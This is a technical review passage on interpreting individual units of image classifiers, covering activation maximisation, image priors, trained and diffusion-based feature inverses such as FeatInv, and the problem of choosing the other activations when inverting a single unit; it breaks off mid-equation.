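# Generating Prototypical Images for Individual Neurons by Feature Inversion, Compared with Automatic Concept Labelling

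## What does it mean to ask what a unit responds to?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories. To get from pixels to scores, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers for each picture. Training, not the network's designers, determines what those numbers stand for. Researchers have two broad ways to find out what one of them stands for. They can produce a picture that shows what increases the number, or they can have a program label it with a word or a sentence.

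Neuroscientists first asked this question about biological neurons. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found one that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the work on artificial networks back to that experiment. Artificial networks are easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can read every number in the network and calculate how each would change if any pixel changed.

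### Layers, channels and units

AlexNet, the classifier that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, is small enough to serve as an example. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) uses a close copy, trained on 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. An image enters as 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. A layer is one step of computation that turns one block of numbers into the next. In the first layer, 96 filters slide across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, 11 pixels wide. At each position, it multiplies the pixels beneath it by those weights and adds up the results. The sums from one filter, laid out by position, form a channel, and all the channels of a layer form its feature map.

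Later layers do the same to the feature map before them, so their numbers depend on larger patches of the picture. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 numbers, and each number depends on a patch up to 163 pixels wide. The next two layers each have 4,096 numbers, which no longer correspond to positions in the picture, and the final layer has 1,000, one per category. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression across the layers of GoogLeNet, a somewhat later classifier, from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

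A neuron outputs one number at one position, and that number is its activation for a given image. A channel applies the same weights at every position, so its 169 neurons in the fifth layer respond to the same pattern in different places. Researchers therefore often treat these neurons together and use the mean or maximum of their activations as the channel's activation. A "unit" is anything that yields one such number, such as a neuron or a channel.

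There is one more sort of unit, and researchers have to add it to the network themselves. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder turns an input into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with the activations of a layer. It takes, say, the 256 activations at one position of the fifth layer, call them h, and rewrites them as a longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero. A common recipe minimises

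‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, no entry of f may be negative, and λ sets the price of every non-zero entry. Each entry of f is an SAE feature. The hope is that a feature stands for one recognisable thing more often than a neuron does.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose one of the 256 channels responds to striped fur, but a researcher does not know this yet. The example is hypothetical but plausible, since *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) reports features inside a classifier that match the fur patterns of jaguars, leopards and tigers.

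The quickest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those with the highest activations, commonly the top nine, which are called natural exemplars. For the striped-fur channel, they might show tigers and tabby cats. Natural exemplars have the great advantage of being real pictures, but a real picture contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from that photograph alone whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Looking at nine photographs doesn't solve the problem if they all show tigers in tall grass, because the unit may be responding to the grass.

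Activation maximisation does away with the collection and searches for an image directly:

x* = arg max over x of [ aᵢ(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is an image, aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i for that image, and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. For a whole channel, aᵢ combines the activations across the grid, and the resulting image tends to be covered in the channel's pattern. The striped-fur channel, for example, might produce orange and black bands with the texture of hair, but no animal.

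A learned inverse is a second network trained to turn the first network's feature maps back into the photographs they came from. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, found that such a network could recover the colours and rough contours of an image even from the first network's final class probabilities. A researcher can give the inverse a feature map in which the striped-fur channel is high and look at the image it produces. The difficulty is that the inverse takes a whole feature map as input, and the researcher is asking about only one of its 256 channels.

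The remaining answer is a concept label, here perhaps "striped fur" or "tiger". A labelling method records activations on a set of images, the probing set, and looks for words that fit the pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that shows nine images in a grid with their activation strengths, followed by an unfinished sentence about what the neuron mainly finds. Its worked examples end with phrases such as "vibrant yellow and orange colors" and "spiders on a spider web". A label is short, easy to search and easy to compare with other labels, but it leaves out details, such as how wide the stripes are in "striped fur".

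### Why the search needs an image prior

Without the penalty R(x), activation maximisation mostly fails. The activation rises as intended, often by a large amount, but the image looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output of a near-copy of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but no person would recognise one in it.

Part of the explanation is that nearly all possible arrangements of 154,587 pixel values look like static. Training included none of them, so nothing has kept the network's activations low for them, and an unconstrained search will find some arrangement of dots that happens to match the weights. The architecture seems to contribute too. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, observe that layers which skip positions or pool neighbouring ones create checkerboard patterns in the pixel-by-pixel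 directions that the search follows. They add that nobody fully understands why the high-frequency patterns form.

Hence the image prior, meaning whatever assumptions about likely images a method brings with it. In the simplest cases R(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes speckle expensive, or the search shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so that a pattern which works only in one exact alignment gains nothing. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues puts these tricks on a common footing by reading the search as drawing samples from a probability distribution. Each step then has the form

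x ← x + ε₁ ∇ log p(unit i | x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(x) + noise,

where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The ε₁ term pulls towards images for which unit i is the most active in its layer, and the ε₂ term towards images that are likely to occur at all. Setting ε₂ to zero amounts to assuming that every image is equally likely, static included, and static is then what one should expect to get.

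A stronger prior comes from a generator, a network that has learned from photographs to produce realistic images. The generator can be the decoder of an autoencoder or part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns codes into images, and the other learns to tell those images from real photographs. The first improves by producing images that the second misclassifies as real. A diffusion model, another kind of generator, learns to remove noise that was added to photographs. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, often guided by a text prompt.

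Both the penalty and the generator can make it harder to tell what a unit responds to. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls the penalty a further "pre-interpretation", made before anybody looks at the picture. A tiger's face in the image for the striped-fur channel might reflect the channel, or it might be there because a generator trained on photographs seldom makes striped fur without a tiger.

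### Many images, one activation

A prior would be necessary even if static were no problem, because activations do not determine a single image. A classifier is useful because it gives the same answer for a flamingo on the left and a flamingo on the right, which requires it to discard the difference. If Φ(x) stands for all the activations of a layer, then for any target Φ₀ there is a set of images with Φ(x) = Φ₀. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, call this set an equivalence class and study what varies within it, because that is the information the layer discards. In a paper the year before, they recovered five visibly different images from the 1,000 final activations for one photograph, and the network's output was practically the same for all five. Inversions of a flamingo from the last layers contained several copies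 of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes.

AlexNet's last layer is linear and turns 4,096 numbers into 1,000, so its inputs can move in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) used this freedom to invert networks built from linear layers. They work backwards from a desired output and add a random vector along the free directions at each layer, which gives a different image every time. For larger image networks, they used a root-finding search from random starts. On handwritten digits, their images scored at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for any other. Images from a one-layer network somewhat resembled digits, but those from networks with two or more layers, and from two modern transformer networks, looked random. Digits are a very small test, but Mahendran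 and Vedaldi had found the same in the AlexNet copy. When they weakened the prior, the inversions still matched the target activations accurately but barely resembled natural images.

The more activations are held fixed, the less the image can vary. The first layer of AlexNet outputs 290,400 numbers, more than the 154,587 pixel values in the input, and the image can be almost fully recovered from them. Fixing the last layer's outputs imposes 1,000 conditions on those pixel values, and fixing a single neuron imposes one. Inverting a whole layer can therefore reproduce a particular photograph fairly well, but many different images give the striped-fur channel an activation of 8. To invert that channel, the prior, or the activations that the researcher chooses for the other 255 channels, must determine nearly all of the picture.

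The images that activate a unit may look very different but still share a concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) discusses a classifier's "grocery store" output, which has to be active for both rows of vegetables and a shopfront seen from the car park. A unit may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, although what counts as related is partly a judgement. Olah and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A single picture or phrase can at best describe such a unit incompletely.

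### Activating, typical, represented

Saying that a picture shows "what the unit responds to" can mean any of three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

Saying that an image shows what a unit responds to may mean only that the image activates the unit. We can measure this by feeding the image to the network, reading aᵢ(x), and comparing it with the values that ordinary photographs produce. Static can pass this test, and an image that passes may also activate other units. According to the 2019 survey, an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike.

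Calling an image prototypical may mean that it is typical of the images that activate the unit. That claim can be judged true or false only once someone specifies which naturally occurring images count. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) likens optimised images to the superstimuli of animal behaviour research, which are simplified inputs outside the usual range that provoke an intense response. The nine photographs that most activate a unit are real, but they are extremes too. A channel that responds most strongly to tigers could still get most of its activation on ordinary images from tabby cats and striped blankets. Averaging does not always produce a typical image either. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) describes a weighted average of the image patches that most activate a neuron, but this average blurs when the patches vary, and if they are very different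 it resembles none of them.

It may also mean, more strongly, that the unit represents what the image depicts. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes a GoogLeNet neuron that responds strongly to natural photographs of ripe strawberries but not to unripe or greyscale ones, because it detects red objects. Similarly, if a tiger photograph activates the imaginary channel, the channel may be detecting stripes, fur, or orange next to black. Pictures of a zebra crossing, a lion and a greyscale tiger would help to separate these possibilities.

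Philosophers disagree about what "represents" should mean, and *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) sets out their main positions. On a causal account, a state represents whatever caused it. This makes error hard to describe, because when someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope caused the state, so the state would have to represent a rope. On an informational account, a state represents what can be recovered from it. On a teleological account, what it represents depends on its function, given how later stages use it. The paper takes the informational view and defines recovery relative to a chosen readout procedure, so the same activations can represent different things under different readouts.

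If a striped blanket activates the striped-fur channel, the blanket is just another cause of activation on the causal account, but on the teleological account the activation is a mistake, provided that later layers use the channel to recognise animals. Pictures of the channel's inputs cannot show whether later layers use it this way. Testing this requires an intervention on the network, such as setting the channel to zero and checking whether the "tiger" score falls.

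## How can activations be turned back into images?

Researchers who turn activations back into images usually start with a whole layer, because it constrains the image far more tightly than a single activation does. They run a photograph x₀ through the network, record the layer's activations Φ₀ = Φ(x₀), and try to produce an image from Φ₀ alone.

The result can be judged by how close its activations Φ(x) are to Φ₀, or by how closely the image x resembles the photograph x₀. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, point out that the early methods each aimed at only one of these. Matching the activations matters more for learning what a network responds to, because an image with quite different activations is not evidence about the ones under study. A round-trip check tests the match by feeding the generated image back through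 the original network and comparing its activations with Φ₀.

### Searching for one image at a time

Mahendran and Vedaldi invert a layer with nearly the same search as activation maximisation. Instead of pushing one activation as high as possible, the search aims at a target value for every activation in the layer. It minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R(x),

where the fraction measures how far the activations of x are from the target, and R(x) is again a penalty on unnatural images. The search again moves in small steps from random noise. The direction of each step is a running average over the last several, which keeps the search from zigzagging. After a few hundred steps, the search continues with steps a tenth as large until the image settles.

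The penalty has two parts. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from the average image, which barely affects moderate values but makes extreme ones very expensive. The other, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2).

When the exponent β is 1, a change from dark to light receives the same penalty whether it happens gradually or in one jump, and the reconstructions have small spikes at the positions that the network samples. Setting β to 2 penalises one big jump more than the same change spread over several small ones, which removes the spikes but also makes real edges fade.

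Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error as the distance between Φ(x) and Φ₀ divided by the average distance between the activations of different photographs, so an error of 100% is about what one would get by picking another photograph at random. The error rarely exceeded 20% across the layers of their AlexNet copy, and was 8.5% for the last layer. Making the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker reduced the last layer's error to 5.3% but made the images look less natural, so they chose the penalty's strength for each layer partly by eye.

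Inversions from the convolutional layers are fuzzy but recognisable copies of the photograph. Inversions from the layers with 4,096 numbers contain parts that resemble those in the photograph but aren't the same. One test image was an abstract pattern outside the 1,000 categories, and its distinctive features were still visible in the inversions from every depth. A preference for smooth images can't have produced these features, so they must have come from the activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted parts of layers. AlexNet's early channels form two groups that exchange no information for the first several layers. Inverting one group recovered mostly coarse colour, while inverting the other recovered mostly fine detail in brightness.

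The search has to start again for every new image, and Dosovitskiy and Brox report that each search takes about six seconds on a graphics processor.

### Training a network to do the inversion

A trained inverse moves that cost to the beginning. In their 2015 work, Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the ImageNet training photographs through a frozen AlexNet and recorded the activations of one layer for each. This gives training pairs, with the activations Φ(xₖ) as the input and the photograph xₖ as the correct answer. A second network f with weights w then learns to minimise

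Σₖ ‖xₖ − f(Φ(xₖ), w)‖²,

the squared difference between each photograph and its reconstruction, added up over all pixels. Each layer needs its own inverse. Once trained, an inverse takes about five milliseconds per image, and nobody has to calculate how the activations depend on each pixel.

A classifier shrinks the picture step by step, so its inverse has to enlarge it again. The inverse for AlexNet's last layer takes in 1,000 numbers, passes them through three layers of 4,096 units each, and rearranges the result into a 4 by 4 grid with 256 channels. Five up-convolutional layers follow. Each doubles the grid's width and height by putting every value in the corner of a 2 by 2 block otherwise filled with zeros, then slides filters over the result. The final output is a 128 by 128 image with red, green and blue channels.

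The reconstruction error roughly doubles between the last convolutional layer and the first layer of 4,096 numbers, but colour and approximate position remain recoverable. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, then inverted the last layer for each version. The reconstructions had the right colours. They then repeated the inversion with only the five largest of the 1,000 activations, and again with all except those five. The picture depended far more on the 995 smaller activations than on the five largest, which correspond to the network's top predictions.

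In the first layer with 4,096 neurons, replacing every non-zero activation with the same positive number left the reconstructions almost unchanged, so nearly all the recoverable information lies in which neurons are active. Setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded the reconstructions more.

A trained inverse has no explicit penalty R(x), but it learns an image prior from its training photographs. For example, HOG is a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each small block of an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG from greyscale versions of photographs and trained the inverse to output the colour originals. The inverse often got the colours of sky, sea, grass and trees right, but in other places it left areas grey or chose a wrong colour. The features contained no colour information, but someone who didn't know the inputs were greyscale might well conclude that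 HOG encodes green.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also let AlexNet's own weights change during training, which turns the pair of networks into an ordinary autoencoder. Reconstructions from the deep layers became much better, as expected, because AlexNet could now learn to keep the information the decoder uses. However, the result no longer describes the original classifier. A decoder is informative about an encoder only if the encoder stays frozen. Representation autoencoders (RAEs), a recent design from research on image generation, pair a frozen, pretrained vision encoder with a decoder that learns to rebuild photographs from the encoder's output. They are designed to generate new images, but the decoder amounts to a learned inverse of a modern encoder.

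### Why squared error produces blur

Reconstructions from deep layers look blurry, and this follows from the loss. Suppose that a pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white) and that, given the activations, both are equally likely. If the inverse outputs c, the expected squared error is

½ · c² + ½ · (1 − c)².

The slope of this expression is 2c − 1, which is zero at c = 0.5. The expected error there is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for an output of 0 or 1. Training therefore pushes the inverse's output towards grey, a value the pixel never has.

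The same holds for whole images. Let μ be the average of all photographs with activations Φ₀, weighted by how likely each one is. Then for any output c,

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − c‖²,

where E stands for the average over those photographs. Only the last term depends on c, so the best output is μ itself. The reconstruction is sharp where the matching photographs agree and blurred where they differ, and Dosovitskiy and Brox accordingly treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much the layer discards.

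However, the average of many photographs is usually not a photograph, and the network may respond to it quite differently. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) give the example of a black and white zebra pattern. If the pattern shifts by the width of one stripe, every pixel is wrong, though a person would barely notice. A uniformly grey image has no stripes, yet its Euclidean distance from the original in pixel values is only half as large. An inverse trained on squared error could therefore erase the pattern that the imaginary striped-fur channel responds to.

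### Comparing features as well as pixels

The 2016 paper replaces the squared error with a loss of three terms:

λ₁ ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(x̂) + λ₃ ‖x̂ − x‖².

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and the λ values set the weight of each term. C(x) stands for the features of x in a fixed comparison network. Dosovitskiy and Brox mostly used features from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. Such features change little when details shift slightly, but they do change when texture disappears. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) later tested distances between deep features against a large set of human judgements of image similarity and found that they agreed with people much better than older measures did.

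The middle term is adversarial, as in a GAN, and D(x̂) is the opposing network D's estimate of the probability that x̂ is a real photograph. The last term is the same pixel error as before.

Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the loss terms in turn while inverting the first of AlexNet's 4,096-unit layers. With the pixel error alone, the images were blurry. Adding only the adversarial term made them sharp, but they showed things that were not in the photograph, because any realistic image that roughly fits the blur gives a low loss. Without the adversarial term, the images became very noisy, since many unnatural images have almost the same features as a natural one. Leaving out the pixel error did the least harm, though it caused artefacts at the borders and made training less stable.

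The table gives the percentage errors for inversions of AlexNet. The number before each slash is the distance from the photograph, and the number after it is the distance from the target activations. An error of 100% again corresponds to a random test image.

| Method | Fifth convolutional layer | First layer of 4,096 | Second layer of 4,096 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
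| 2015 inverse (squared error) | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| 2016 inverse (three terms) | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The search matches the activations best but the photograph worst, and the 2015 inverse matches the photograph best. To measure how well a blurry image reproduces the activations, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained the newer network on pixel error alone for the first layer of 4,096 units. Its images were closer to the photographs than those of the full method (46% error against 55%), but on the round-trip check their activations were much further off (79% against 48%).

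They also ran a longer version of the check. They inverted the activations of a photograph, fed the result back through AlexNet, inverted the new activations, and repeated this up to 20 times. The picture changed very little over several rounds with the three-term loss, but it quickly drifted from the original with pixel error alone.

### Sampling what the layer discards

All of these trained inverses return one image per feature map, although many images share the same activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding random noise into the inverse so that each run would give a different picture. They explain that this doesn't work because the training set pairs each feature map with only one photograph, so nothing in the loss encourages variety.

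Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, model the discarded information explicitly. They begin with an autoencoder for photographs, whose encoder E produces a code of 128 numbers in their main experiments. The code has to cover both what the classifier keeps and what it discards. Next they train an invertible network t, meaning one that can run backwards without losing anything. It takes the code, with the classifier's activations as a side input, and outputs a vector v of the same length. The loss for one photograph is, up to a constant,

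½ ‖v‖² − log |det ∇t|, with v = t(E(x) | Φ(x)).

The first part pulls v towards zero, and on its own it would let t map every code to the same point. The second part prevents this because it falls when t spreads the codes out. Together they make v follow a standard normal distribution whatever the activations are, so v should contain only information missing from the activations.

To invert Φ₀, one draws a random v, runs t backwards with Φ₀ as the side input, and decodes the resulting code into an image. A new v gives a new image for the same activations. Whatever stays the same across these images is information that the layer has kept.

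Rombach and colleagues compare image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard classifier turns each image in two sets, one generated and one real, into a list of features. FID then compares the mean m and the covariance matrix S of these features:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½).

Lower FID values mean that the two sets of images have more similar statistics. On animal photographs, the new method scored 23.6 for AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and the 2016 inverse scored 25.2. For the final class probabilities, the scores were 27.4 and 352.6. The new method's advantage is largest where the network has discarded the most information. But FID compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't measure whether an individual image has the activations it should.

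Rombach and colleagues also applied the method to FaceNet, a network for recognising faces. They generated 250 images for each of 100 photographs and found that the variation between images grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the layer. Head pose varied more in deeper layers, but glasses stayed in place at every depth. This suggests that FaceNet relies on glasses to identify people and may fail when someone puts on a pair.

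Because v is explicit, one can also hold it fixed and change only the activations. Rombach and colleagues did this with a photograph of a Siamese cat and a nearly identical copy, altered so that a classifier labelled it "mountain lion". In the images decoded from the classifier's deeper layers, the content shifts towards a mountain lion.

### Diffusion models as inverses

A diffusion model can also give many images for one set of activations. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, train one that receives the activations as an extra input. The training loss, as *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) writes it, is

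‖g(x + ε, Φ(x)) − ε‖.

Here ε is the added noise, which the model g learns to predict from the noisy photograph and the activations.

The best prediction is again an average, but the model avoids the same blur by predicting many times as the noise shrinks. If noise with standard deviation σ has turned the black-or-white pixel from before into 0.6, the average of its possible original values is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1/σ²)), which is 0.52 for σ = 1 and 0.92 for σ = 0.2. The prediction is therefore nearly grey early in the process. As the noise shrinks, a slight random bias towards white grows until the pixel is white, and a different random start can lead to a black pixel.

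The activations here are 2,048 numbers from ResNet50, a classifier much deeper than AlexNet. Each number is the average of one channel of the last feature map over all positions, an operation called pooling. A small layer reduces them to 512 numbers, which adjust the activations in every block of the diffusion model.

Bordes and colleagues mainly wanted to examine self-supervised networks, which learn without category labels by producing similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, such as a cropped copy and a greyscale one. Across repeated samples, the generated images kept the object's size, the background colours, and whether the photograph was in colour or greyscale. The representation therefore retains details that many researchers had assumed it discards because the alterations change them. Most of the expected invariance was in the projector, a small extra network added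 on top during training that researchers usually throw away afterwards.

This reading assumes that the diffusion model uses everything in its input. If it doesn't use some detail, that detail will vary between samples even though the network's activations contain it. A check by Bordes and colleagues partly supports the assumption. They fed the generated images back through the network and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their 2,048 activations were to those of each generated image. For most of the self-supervised networks, the photograph that supplied the original activations ranked first almost every time, with mean ranks between 1.00 and 1.16. For a ResNet50 trained on category labels, the mean rank was 5.65. These are good results, but a photograph can rank first even if its activations are not very close to those of the generated image.

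### FeatInv and the spatial layout

Pooling discards information about where things are in an image. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) keep this information by giving a diffusion model the whole feature map from just before pooling. For ResNet50, this map has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels each. They also inverted ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional classifier, and SwinV2, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and passes information between them. They note that Rathjens and colleagues (2024) had already extended the earlier kind of inverse, which produces one image per feature map, to vision transformers.

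FeatInv uses MiniSD, a pretrained version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion that produces 256 by 256 pixel images, and keeps all its weights frozen. It steers MiniSD with a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of MiniSD's blocks that receives the feature map and adds its outputs to those of the frozen blocks. The connecting layers are initialized to zero, so at the start of training the combined model behaves exactly like MiniSD.

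The feature map is much coarser than the grid inside MiniSD, which has 32 by 32 positions and 320 channels. FeatInv therefore enlarges the map by interpolating between neighbouring positions, and a small convolutional network then converts its channels. MiniSD also requires a text prompt. FeatInv always uses "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", which doesn't describe what the photograph shows.

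Training uses MiniSD's own noise-prediction loss,

‖ε − g(xₜ, t, prompt, Φ(x))‖²,

where xₜ is the noisy version of the photograph at step t. No term compares the activations of the finished image with the target. If they match, it is because the ControlNet has learned which photographs go with which feature maps. Each inverse took three passes through the ImageNet training set, or about 45 to 60 hours on two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors. Generating 10,000 test images took a further 12 hours on one of them, so each image takes about four seconds, not far from the cost of the old search.

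The test images came from feature maps of validation photographs, ten for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Neukirch and colleagues report three measures. The first is the cosine similarity between the original feature map and the one that the generated image produces. At each position, it is

cos = (φ · φ̂) / (‖φ‖ ‖φ̂‖),

where φ and φ̂ are the channel values in the two maps. A value of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The reported figure is the median over positions. The top-5 match is the share of generated images for which the classifier's top category for the original photograph is among its five highest. The stricter top-1 match requires it to be the highest. FID measures how natural the images look as a set.

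For comparison, Neukirch and colleagues trained the same system on pooled features, copying the averaged values to every position.

| Classifier | Features | Cosine similarity | Top-5 match (top-1) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | full map | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | full map | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | full map | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 11.56 |
| ResNet50 | pooled | 0.09 | 47% (22%) | 26.37 |
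| ConvNeXt | pooled | 0.18 | 42% (18%) | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 0.14 | 47% (23%) | 36.21 |

The pooled images in the table have an FID between 26 and 36. MiniSD scores about 29 when given only a category name, so by this measure the pooled images look about as natural as its ordinary output. Although someone who saw only the pictures would have little reason to distrust them, their feature maps point in directions almost unrelated to the targets, and more than half of the images lose the original category from the top five.

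Much of the images' natural appearance comes from MiniSD itself. Its guidance scale sets how strongly the text prompt influences the image. The best setting was 1.75 with the full map and 8 with pooled features, which didn't produce natural-looking images without that strong influence from the prompt.

Averaging cannot explain all of the mismatch. The three classifiers compute their category scores from the pooled features, so any image that reproduced those features would also reproduce the scores. A top-5 match of 42% therefore means that the pooled inverse often failed to reproduce those features. The model of Bordes and colleagues may well reproduce features more accurately, but the two tests are hard to compare because one ranks whole pooled vectors and the other compares feature maps position by position.

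The results for the full map are much better, but the top-5 match overstates them. When Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD only category names, with no feature map, ConvNeXt still placed the named category in its top five for 92% of the images, compared with 94% for inverted feature maps. A picture of any toucan will usually pass this test, whether or not it resembles the toucan in the photograph. Cosine similarity is a stricter measure, and 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees. This is much closer than chance, since random directions in a space with a thousand dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but still far from an exact match.

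### Does the image work for other networks?

An image could also match one classifier's activations through patterns that are meaningless to people and other classifiers, like the random-looking digits of Pattichis and colleagues. To test this, Neukirch and colleagues generated images from each classifier's feature maps and showed them to the other two. In every combination, the tested classifier's original top category stayed among its five highest for 85% to 95% of the images. ConvNeXt, for example, scored 85% on images from ResNet50's features and 95% on those from SwinV2's. The images are therefore unlikely to exploit quirks of a single network, though the frozen MiniSD would make this rare anyway.

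In the test, images from SwinV2's features preserved ResNet50's top prediction 77% of the time, but images from ResNet50's own features did so only 63% of the time. The inverse for ResNet50 is evidently weaker. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the features themselves and argue that modern classifiers have a different kind of feature space. Images from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 features reproduce colours and fine details, while those from ResNet50 often show only the right sort of object in the right place.

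Their additional experiments complicate this explanation. A ResNet50 with nearly the same design but a newer training procedure reached a cosine similarity of 0.50 instead of 0.40, so age and architecture do not fully explain the differences. More importantly, the results depend heavily on the design of the inverse. Replacing the small convolutional network that prepares SwinV2's feature map with a more flexible one based on attention lowered the cosine similarity from 0.57 to 0.37 and the top-5 match from 95% to 79%, even though the classifier and its features were the same. A poor reconstruction may therefore mean that the layer has discarded the information, or only that the inverse has failed to use it.

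FeatInv needs a separate inverse for each classifier and layer, and Neukirch and colleagues tested it only on the last feature map before pooling. They also tried it on artworks, which differ in style from the ImageNet photographs used in training. The inverse for ConvNeXt still recovered what the artworks showed, but it changed their style noticeably more than it changed the style of ordinary photographs.

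## How does an inverse yield an image for one unit?

A learned inverse takes the activations of a whole layer as input, but a researcher who wants an image for one neuron has chosen only that neuron's activation. In AlexNet's first layer of 4,096 neurons, that leaves 4,095 activations to choose. If they were all set to zero, the image might reflect the inverse more than the neuron, because no ordinary photograph produces such a feature map and the inverse was not trained to decode one.

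Methods differ mainly in how they get the missing numbers. Some search for them, and others take them from real photographs.

### What should the other activations be?

Suppose a layer has two units. Across photographs, each has a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The first might respond to striped fur and the second to tall grass, in a dataset where most tigers stand in grass. A researcher sets the first unit to 5 to see what it responds to, and has to choose a value for the second.

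The obvious choice is to leave the second unit at its mean of 1. An activation of 1 is perfectly ordinary, but it rarely occurs together with a 5 in the first unit. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. It counts standard deviations from the mean while allowing for correlations:

D = √[ (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m) ],

where h is the list of activations, m is their mean and S is their covariance matrix. If the two units lie u and v above their means, this becomes

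D² = (u² − 2 · 0.8 · u · v + v²) / (1 − 0.8²).

Here u = 4 and v = 0, so D² = 16 / 0.36 = 44.4, and D is about 6.7.

The researcher could instead move the second unit to its conditional mean, its average value when the first unit is at 5. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the conditional mean is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. Then v = 3.2, D² = (16 − 20.48 + 10.24) / 0.36 = 16, and D = 4. No other value for the second unit gives a smaller distance, because 5 is already four standard deviations above the first unit's own mean. The probability density at (5, 4.2) is about 1.5 million times that at (5, 1).

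With more units, the problem gets worse. Suppose that the other units in a layer together predict a share R² of the chosen unit's variance. If all of them stay at their means while the chosen unit goes up by k standard deviations, then

D = k / √(1 − R²).

In the example, R² is 0.8² = 0.64. If the other units predicted 95% of the variance, the same activation of 5 would give a distance of almost 18.

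However, using the conditional mean can make the image misleading. An image decoded from (5, 4.2) looks typical of photographs that activate the first unit strongly, but it shows tall grass as well as striped fur. Someone who doesn't know about the second unit could easily conclude that the first one responds to grass. Decoding (5, 1) would isolate the first unit, but the inverse was trained on hardly any examples of that combination.

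The normal distribution is also a simplification, because many activations in these networks cannot be negative and are often exactly zero. If the first unit responds to both tigers and striped blankets, the conditional mean of the other units' activations lies between the two cases and may fit neither.

### Searching the input of an inverse

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, let a search choose the whole code. They take the three-term inverse that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained for the first layer of 4,096 neurons in a close copy of AlexNet, and use it as a generator G. The search looks for

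c* = arg max over c of [ aᵢ(G(c)) − λ ‖c‖ ],

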